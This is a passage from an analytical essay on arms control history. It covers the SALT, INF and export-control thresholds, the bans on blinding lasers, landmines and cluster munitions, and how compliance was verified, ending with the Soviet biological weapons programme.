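The Soviet warhead figures are estimates that assume each missile carried a full load, which was probably not always true. The Pentagon's public totals, which include bombers, are lower but also rose between mid-1972 and January 1979, from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) revised the Soviet totals, but changed the figures for 1972 and 1979 by no more than about 2%.

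The negotiators left warheads out of the deal on purpose. An American briefing paper reproduced as *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) recommends the deal partly because it "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the talks for the United States, said he wished he had thought harder about the implications. Arms Control Wonk (2016), an arms control blog, rejects that excuse and argues that all the main participants knew warhead numbers would rise sharply.

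Nixon and Kissinger seem to have misjudged who would benefit. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the decision, argues that they hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. Some Soviet missiles were also much larger. The biggest, the SS-18, could eventually carry ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three, so a rule that counted each missile as one launcher came to favor the Soviet Union.

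The interim agreement expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it. Its successor, SALT II, limited how many missiles could have multiple warheads and how many warheads each could carry. The United States never ratified SALT II, and actual cuts came only with the START treaty of 1991.

### The INF Treaty and a missile said to fly 480 kilometres

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty while inspectors from the other side watched.

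Similar missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. The American cruise missile that the treaty abolished was a version of the navy's Tomahawk, which remained in service at sea. Russia later built a comparable naval missile, the Kalibr. In October 2015 small Russian warships on the Caspian Sea fired Kalibrs at targets in Syria about 1,500 km away. The treaty allowed this, but firing the same missiles from trucks on the shore would have broken it.

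The dispute that ended the treaty concerned a missile that, by the American account, was fired from trucks. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. The treaty allowed a country to test a naval or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and had then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

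Russia denied this. In January 2019 its military showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile container, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. American diplomats stayed away. The display could not have settled the matter, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, and nobody can determine that by looking at a container. The United States did not publish its tracking data, so outsiders had to decide which government to believe, and NATO's members sided with Washington.

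More evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at their country 23 times since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, but a flight of that length fits the American account much better than the Russian one.

Russia made accusations too. It objected to the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which resembled the ones that fire Tomahawks from US ships. The United States replied that the site lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In August 2019, less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk from the ground using a launcher of the same family. The launch made Russia's worry look more reasonable, though it did not prove that the Romanian site could do the same.

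Russia also complained about armed drones and about the target missiles that the United States used in missile-defence tests, which Washington said the treaty permitted. The complaint about drones had some merit. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, and it banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons over the prohibited ranges. A large armed drone arguably fits that description. The United States answered that drones come home and missiles don't, which is a sensible distinction but was not part of the treaty's definition.

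By then, both governments valued the treaty less than they had in 1987. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty did not bind China, and that American strategists were also worried about Chinese missiles. Both sides suspended the treaty in February 2019, and the United States withdrew that August.

Costlow suggests another cause, that the New START treaty's limits on long-range weapons may have pushed Russia towards shorter-range ones. The timing counts against this, at least for the 9M729, because Coats said that programme began in the mid-2000s, and the United States and Russia didn't sign New START until 2010.

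No treaty has replaced the INF rule. In 2024 the United States sent a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. After the INF treaty collapsed, Russia had declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium.

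### Drones under a rule for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, also from 1987, is a set of export guidelines without the force of a treaty. It now has 35 member governments. Members promise a "strong presumption" against exporting any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple early nuclear warhead, and the distance was about what a new nuclear state might need in a regional war.

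Under the guidelines, a missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km is over the line if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km, so a seller can't avoid the limit by advertising it with a heavier load. Sellers still offered missiles with specifications just inside the line. Russia offered an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 km. After India joined the regime in 2016, the partners tested a version with a much longer range.

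Drones were in the guidelines from the start, because an unmanned aircraft can carry a warhead on a one-way trip. In 1987 these were mostly target drones and reconnaissance craft. Large reusable drones came later, such as the American Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 1,000 km. The Reaper fell into the most restricted category, alongside ballistic missiles, while a crewed fighter that carries more bombs over a similar distance was outside the regime. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to several countries that had wanted American ones.

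The United States proposed relaxing the rule for slower drones, but the members decide by consensus and did not agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would act alone and treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted category, whose export members may approve case by case. This change covered Reapers and most other large drones but not typical cruise missiles, which fly faster. In January 2025 the Biden administration made it easier to export missile technology to close partners. That September, the second Trump administration said it would review sales of large military drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

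None of this broke the guidelines, which leave each government to decide on its own exports. It was also a fair response to a rule that treated a slow surveillance aircraft like a ballistic missile. But other members, including Russia, can now reinterpret the guidelines to suit their own industries.

Iran's Shahed-136, one of the most important weapons of recent years, falls well below the 500 kg figure. The drone, which Russia has used in very large numbers against Ukraine, can fly more than 1,000 km but carries a warhead of only about 50 kg, so the regime covers such drones only in its less restricted category. Iran isn't a member, but a member could sell something similar without facing the presumption of refusal.

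### Why effort moves, and what the limits still achieved

In all four cases the number was a proxy for something harder to measure. Tonnage stood for a ship's fighting power, launchers for the damage a nuclear force could do, the INF range limits for how little warning a missile would give, and the export regime's figures for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon. A proxy may work well when officials choose it, because nobody yet has a reason to design around it. Once it becomes a legal limit, engineers have a very good reason to look for ways to get the same capability while complying with it. The same worry applies to thresholds in training compute.

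How much harm this does depends on how good the substitute is. A cruiser was a poor replacement for a battleship, so the Washington treaty held back naval power even though everyone built cruisers. Seventy treaty cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each come to at most 700,000 tons. The United States alone gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The comparison is rough, because that total includes old ships and tonnage is a poor measure of cost, but it suggests that only part of the shipbuilding effort moved to cruisers.

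The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) treats the interwar treaties as mutually beneficial. Costlow is much more sceptical, arguing that the treaty mainly ratified cuts that governments had already decided on. Britain was reducing its naval budget, and Japan's navy minister privately admitted that his country could not afford its planned fleet. But Costlow also quotes Japanese naval officials who warned during the talks that failure would bring a building race "far keener than at present". If they were right, the treaty prevented some spending that a lack of money alone would not have.

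The Washington Treaty did not prevent war. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes its aim as leaving each navy strong enough to defend itself but not strong enough to attack without a huge gamble. Japan took that gamble in 1941, five years after the limits had ended.

SALT I had the opposite problem, because several warheads on one missile were more useful to a military planner than several missiles. The launcher freeze still had some effect. FAS's *SALT 1* reports that the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 intercontinental missiles a year during the negotiations. Five more years at that rate would have added about 1,000 silos, each of which could later have held a missile with several warheads. The Soviet Union might have slowed down without the freeze, but if it hadn't, the United States would have had no agreement to point to.

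The INF Treaty is arguably the most successful of these treaties. Under it, a class of ground-launched nuclear missiles disappeared from Europe for about a quarter of a century. Naval and air-launched missiles could do much the same job, but they needed ships or aircraft, which cost more than trucks and were harder to hide on land.

The export regime's record is harder to judge because nobody can count the missiles that countries didn't build. The regime probably helped stop the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq and abandoned in the early 1990s after American pressure and export controls. It did not stop North Korea, which stayed outside the regime and sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan.

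## What happens when the line is a design feature? Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Since 1995 states have banned three types of conventional weapon by describing how they work: lasers that blind, mines that a person sets off, and bombs or shells that scatter smaller explosives. An engineer can usually tell whether a weapon fits such a definition by taking it apart, without guessing what its owner plans to do with it. Weapons that the definitions leave out stay legal, and most were left out deliberately.

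### A laser designed to blind

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It protects only unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind corrective lenses. Because the ban covers weapons with several combat functions, a manufacturer can't make a blinding weapon legal by adding a second one, such as jamming sensors. The 1899 gas declaration left that kind of gap by covering only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gases.

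The rest of the sentence narrows the ban. "Specifically designed" excludes a rangefinder that happens to damage someone's eyes. "Permanent" excludes dazzlers, which use bright light to stop a driver or gunner from seeing for a short time. "Unenhanced" excludes lasers aimed at binoculars and gunsights, even though the lenses concentrate the beam and may blind the soldier looking through them. Article 3 also exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, although Article 2 requires feasible precautions against it, including training. The protocol also bans selling or giving the weapons to anyone, but it does not mention developing or stockpiling them.

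Whether a laser injures the eye can depend as much on distance as on design. The Federation of American Scientists notes that looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail. The same device may dazzle a driver at 300 metres and injure one at ten. American troops used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq, and accidents with them injured some soldiers' eyes. In February 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a green laser, which China denied. Even if the Philippine account is accurate, the device would probably have been legal, because the blindness was temporary.

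States agreed on the ban before any army had fielded blinding lasers widely. They adopted it on 13 October 1995 at a conference in Vienna (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The United States had opposed the idea nine months earlier. An American delegate argued that the problems a ban would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian gain, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The final wording avoided most of those problems by letting armies use lasers against optics and sensors.

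There is no confirmed case since then of an army using a laser built to blind people permanently. China, Russia and the United States have joined the protocol but not the treaties banning landmines or cluster munitions.

One explanation is that armies gave up very little under the ban. They kept their rangefinders, target designators and dazzlers, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot that enemy instead. The American change of position fits this explanation well. But blinding lasers had some military value. The beam arrives instantly and silently, and a Chinese company was marketing a portable model at arms fairs in 1995. Revulsion at deliberate blinding probably helped too. The two causes are hard to separate because no army has yet fought a war in which it badly needed the weapon. Campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as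 a model.

### The mine that a footstep sets off

In the mine treaty text that UNMAS publishes, the test is whether a mine is designed for a person to set off, regardless of the size of its charge or where a soldier lays it.

The ban on anti-personnel mines does not cover a weapon that a soldier fires by remote control, as Military Wiki notes of the Claymore. The Claymore is a curved plastic case that throws about 700 steel balls in one direction. It is legal if a soldier watches the path and presses a switch when an enemy patrol appears, but if the soldier attaches a tripwire and leaves, it works as an anti-personnel mine, and a child can set it off years later. The distinction exists because somebody looks at the victim before a command-detonated mine explodes.

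The word "designed" is a problem here because an army could say the manufacturer never meant the Claymore to be used with a tripwire. Canada's statute, published by Justice Canada, addresses this by covering a mine "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way, so a soldier's modification counts as well as the manufacturer's plan.

Mines meant for vehicles are also exempt. Many need well over 100 kg of pressure to detonate, so a person can normally walk across one unharmed. The exemption holds even for mines with anti-handling devices, which can kill enemy engineers who try to remove the mines.

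The dispute is about vehicle mines that go off too easily. *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, gives the treaty's definition of an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. A farmer who brushes against a mine in long grass isn't disturbing it intentionally. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many member states conclude that a mine that explodes in that situation is an anti-personnel mine, even if it is labelled an anti-vehicle mine.

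The same argument applies to some of the main fuses. A tilt rod is a thin pole that sticks up from a mine so that the underside of a passing tank will push it over, but a person on foot can push it over too. Either a truck or a cyclist can set off a tripwire stretched across a road. Some members, including France and Britain, have answered that the treaty covers only mines designed for people and that vehicle mines belong in other negotiations.

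The campaigners' reading fits the treaty's humanitarian aim better, and the word "intentionally" would add little under the other reading. The opposing side can point to the word "designed", since the designer of a tilt rod intended it for tanks. The treaty's members have never settled the question, so two armies can both claim to comply while one lays mines that the other considers illegal.

At the final talks in Oslo in 1997, the negotiators did refuse one large exception. The United States wanted to keep certain self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, and when the other states said no, it stayed out of the treaty. The ban covers anti-personnel mines that switch themselves off after a few hours as well as those that last for decades.

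### Five conditions for a legal cluster weapon

The cluster munitions treaty takes the opposite approach and allows exemptions for better technology. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives, called submunitions. Older types scatter dozens or hundreds of these over a wide area, and some fail to explode on landing but can explode later if somebody touches them.

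The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kg each. It excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or radar-confusing chaff, those that produce only electrical or electronic effects, and those designed exclusively for air defence. It also exempts explosive weapons that meet all five of a further set of conditions.

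The treaty gives two aims for the whole list, to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The table pairs each condition with the harm it most plausibly addresses and applies it to two weapons. Bonus is a Franco-Swedish artillery shell for attacking armoured vehicles. The CBU-105, an American bomb with the same purpose, releases 40 small explosive discs.

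| Condition | Harm it addresses | Bonus | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Blanketing a wide area | Yes, two | No, 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Large numbers of small, easily overlooked bomblets | Yes, about 6.5 kg | No, about 3.4 kg |
| Each detects and engages a single target | Hitting whatever happens to be below | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Live duds on the ground | Yes | Yes |
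| Electronic self-deactivation | Duds whose self-destruct mechanism also fails | Yes | Yes |

The Bonus shell passes all five tests. Once it opens, each of its two submunitions spins as it falls and scans the ground with sensors. If a submunition recognises a vehicle, it fires a slug of metal down at it. If it finds nothing, it is supposed to destroy itself, and if that fails, the battery runs down and leaves the fuse without power. The CBU-105 has similar sensors and safety features but fails the tests for number and weight, so it is illegal for members. An older American artillery shell with 88 bomblets of about 200 grams each fails all five tests.

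Because of recent experience, the negotiators didn't settle for a self-destruct requirement alone. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel used a bomblet with a self-destruct fuse and a supposed failure rate of about 1%, but clearance teams found far more duds than that rate implied. Requiring several features together protects civilians when one works badly, and limiting the number of bomblets in a shell also limits how many duds it can leave.

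The treaty's criteria still cover design rather than performance, because it sets no maximum failure rate. A new weapon could meet all five conditions and still fail often in use. The CBU-105 illustrates the risk, since some of its discs failed to explode in Yemen in 2015 despite their sensors and safety features.

The definition also allows substitutes. The United States developed a rocket warhead that sprays about 180,000 tungsten fragments over an area where an older warhead would have scattered bomblets. It contains no submunitions, so it falls outside the definition. It leaves no bomblets for a child to find, but it still hits everyone within range.

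### What the mine and cluster bans achieved

Members of both treaties have destroyed many weapons. Under the mine treaty, commonly called the Ottawa Treaty, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Croatia declared itself clear in March 2026. The counts come from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on Landmine Monitor 2026, the campaign's annual report.

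Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) reports that 42 members of the cluster treaty have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, an average of 120 each, far above the exemption's limit of nine. An official paper by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) says members have destroyed every stockpile they reported. There is no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring the weapons since it joined.

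Casualty figures are less encouraging. The recorded number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but has since risen. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* reports 6,279 casualties in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020.

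About half of the 2025 casualties were in two countries that never joined the mine treaty. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians are returning to former front lines. The totals also include casualties from vehicle mines, homemade mines and unexploded shells, so they reflect the state of the world's wars at least as much as the effect of the treaty.

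Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish news report, ranks this as the third-highest annual total since records began in 2010, behind a peak of 1,172 in 2022. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, reports that the total was nearly 240% higher than in 2024, which implies roughly 315 casualties that year. Ukraine had 927 of the 2025 casualties. Attacks caused most of the casualties, and duds left on the ground killed or injured 117 people.

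Neither treaty binds the biggest military powers. The mine treaty has 162 members, and *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, lists Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea among the countries outside it. The cluster munitions treaty has 112 members. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) names 18 countries, all outside the treaty, that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The 18 include all seven countries listed above.

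Global Rift argues that the mine treaty made landmines shameful, so that even the main countries that refused to join largely avoided using them for years. That may be right, but those countries also fought few wars in which they needed large minefields. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that had not joined the treaty. Shame about cluster munitions seems to affect many governments outside the treaty, but not those with the largest arsenals.

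### Why Russia's neighbours left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes this as the first time a state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Lithuania's government argued that Russia uses cluster munitions and that a small country facing a large army shouldn't give up a weapon that works well against troops spread over a wide area.

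Twelve days later Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they wanted to leave the mine treaty, which no state had left before, and Finland followed in April. All five cited the threat from Russia. According to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025), the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

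These governments are preparing to acquire landmines. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that opposes the withdrawals, says Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers and Finland plans to make one million starting in 2028, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed since 1999. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, so the new ones would roughly replace them.

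The case for leaving rests on geography and Russia's behaviour. The five countries have long borders with Russia or its ally Belarus and much smaller armies than Russia, which isn't bound by the treaty. In 2023 Russian minefields in southern Ukraine stopped armoured columns and forced engineers to clear paths on foot under fire.

Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, answers that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war and hurt almost nobody but civilians. About 84% of the 2025 victims whose status is known were civilians, which supports his claim about who gets hurt. The figure is weak evidence about military value, because a minefield can work by slowing or diverting attackers, and casualty records don't measure that. Mark Hiznay of Landmine Monitor also objects, in a report by Common Dreams, that clearing mines and helping the victims can take decades.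 Finland and Poland would mostly be laying mines on their own soil, so their own citizens would bear much of this burden.

The strength of the military case for leaving the treaty depends on what the treaty already allowed. Its members can lay anti-tank mines, protect them with anti-handling devices and fire Claymores by remote control. Leaving also lets them use mines that work unattended against people on foot. These mines offer a real advantage against the small infantry groups that Russia often sends forward in Ukraine, which can walk through an anti-tank minefield. But drones can now attack the same groups, and their operators can see whom they are attacking. The five governments have a serious argument, but the war in Ukraine doesn't show how much of the value of Russia's minefields came from the banned type.

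Ukraine is in a different legal position because it is already at war. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a state in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. That July, Ukraine instead gave notice that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasts.

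Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has given the aggressor an advantage because only one side was keeping the ban. Ukraine's mine action platform reported in February 2026 that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country. Ukraine's own record under the treaty was poor. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and in November 2024 the United States decided to send it anti-personnel mines, which treaty members may not acquire.

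Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada and the UN also say the treaty doesn't allow it. They have the better legal argument, because Article 20 exists to stop a state from leaving during a war. The objection that this is unfair to a country under attack is strong, but the drafters plainly considered wartime and decided against an exception.

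Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both Ukraine and Russia use the weapons. According to Handicap International, the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a plan to deliver nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions to Ukraine. They would come from Turkey through private companies, including a Bulgarian one. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, which forbids members to assist with transfers.

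The withdrawals have not yet spread far beyond Russia's borders. Vanuatu joined the cluster treaty in September 2025, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) records that Lebanon joined the mine treaty in May 2026, despite being in an armed conflict.

### Absolute promises and narrow definitions

Article 1 of both the mine and cluster treaties contains an absolute prohibition, worded "never under any circumstances". The exceptions come in Article 2, where they look like part of the definition. A Bonus shell, for example, is legal because the cluster treaty doesn't define it as a cluster munition. The EU's nudification ban uses a similar method, since a system with adequate safeguards can fall outside the prohibited class. The laser protocol instead puts its promise and most of its qualifications in a single sentence.

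This arrangement suits both sides of a negotiation. Campaigners get a simple rule they can defend in public, and armies keep the weapons they care about most. It also lets lawyers and engineers decide whether a fuse or a shell is legal, years before anyone uses it. A commander under attack can't claim that necessity justifies a banned mine, because the treaty has no exception for necessity.

The disadvantage is that an absolute promise can't be adjusted when a member's circumstances change. The mine treaty allows no reservations, so Finland couldn't keep mines for its eastern border without leaving the treaty and giving up all its other obligations too. An older set of rules, the amended Protocol II to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, permits anti-personnel mines on conditions such as fencing and marking the minefield, or fitting the mines with self-destruct devices. Russia, China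 and the United States accepted it, and the five states that left the mine treaty are still bound by it. But Russia has still laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale.

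## How was compliance checked, and when did checking fail?

Russia's mining of large parts of Ukraine was obvious without inspectors. Most of what arms treaties forbid is easier to hide, such as a stockpile in a bunker or extra missiles in a forest. Negotiators therefore had to consider what they would be able to see, and they sometimes banned only what their instruments could detect.

### Three inspections or seven

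In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air from abroad by using aircraft to collect the radioactive dust. An underground explosion left only a tremor, and nobody could reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake with the seismographs of the time. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

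By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year, and the United States had lowered its demand to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected that inspectors would be spies. He also believed an American negotiator had told Soviet officials that about three would be enough, so he thought he had already met the American terms. The negotiator denied saying this, and President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept so few. The two sides also disagreed about how an inspection would work, so agreeing on five might not have produced a treaty.

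The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspections, and it permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out well over a thousand tests underground.

### Satellites and the SALT agreements

SALT I also had no inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to hide its missile forces deliberately. These promises mattered because each side would otherwise have been free to block satellite monitoring by covering its missiles.

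Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile, so SALT II, signed in 1979, used a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from outside the country, so neither had to inspect the other's missiles up close.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on the same methods. They detected one Soviet violation early, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit it. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, well before it could operate. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union later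 dismantled it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF missiles were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could easily lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how American officials then concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended dropping inspections entirely.

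The final treaty limited permanent monitoring to one plant on each side. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and watched the factory gate around the clock. The plant was still making a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors measured any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. They could also X-ray missile canisters as they left and look inside a canister up to eight times a year. The X-rays showed whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted one. Soviet inspectors did the same job outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

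The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to listed missile bases, at first up to 20 a year and later ten. All inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. Even if they had continued, they might have missed the disputed 9M729, because the team at Votkinsk monitored a ballistic missile plant and the 9M729 is a cruise missile.

### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a whole civilian industry, so routine inspections reach only a sample of sites each year. The OPCW's inspectors compare a plant's equipment, records and sometimes chemical samples with what its government has declared. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 industry visits a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to visit every site once, although inspectors return more often to sites that handle the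 most dangerous chemicals.

Inspectors checked much more closely where states had declared weapons. They watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

Both procedures start from what a state chooses to declare. For undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. It may also cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, an arrangement known as managed access.

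No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser that finds nothing looks foolish, may have exposed an intelligence source, and can expect a demand to inspect its own laboratories. The accused state can also have five days before inspectors enter the site, which is long enough to clean up a small laboratory. Defenders of the procedure argue that it deters cheating even if unused, which may be true but is hard to test.

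For a decade after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW asked about gaps in its declaration and never judged it complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation said that more than a hundred sites might have been connected to the old programme. Syria's declared stockpile had been destroyed, but the declaration had left out a good deal.

### Nuclear safeguards

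Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works rather like an auditor. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors check the accounts, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency aims to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing, an amount it sets at 8 kg for plutonium.

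An audit of declared material reveals little about undeclared material. Before 1991 Iraq worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement that gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples.

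North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors discovered a discrepancy in its declaration but other governments did not find a response that stopped the programme. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the chemistry of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors discovered the discrepancy.

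### The Soviet germ programme

The worst failure came under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW to check compliance. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

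The Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons work around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to develop vaccines and other medical products, and which did some of that work. Biopreparat eventually ran dozens of institutes and plants, and the whole programme, including the military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics.

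The largest known production site was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, who ran it before he moved to the United States in 1992, said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. Other specialists doubt some of his claims, but American teams who later helped dismantle the plant found ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but it couldn't send investigators to the city, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team there in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of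 the laboratory. Animals had died farther along the same line. Meselson concluded that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site, which President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four institutes. The team found fermenters and aerosol test chambers that made little sense for vaccine work, but its hosts denied any offensive purpose.

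In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, starting with civilian ones. Russians toured American pharmaceutical plants, and Western teams saw more of Biopreparat. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before anyone from the West had entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, which remain closed to outsiders.

Inspections in the 1970s might have made the programme harder to run. Stepnogorsk's bunkers, huge fermenters and bomb-filling equipment would have been difficult to explain away. Weapons work at the smaller institutes would have been harder to identify, because research on plague for a vaccine looks much like research on plague for a weapon. Even the 1991 team, which knew from Pasechnik what to look for, could not get its hosts to admit anything.

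### The protocol that failed in 2001

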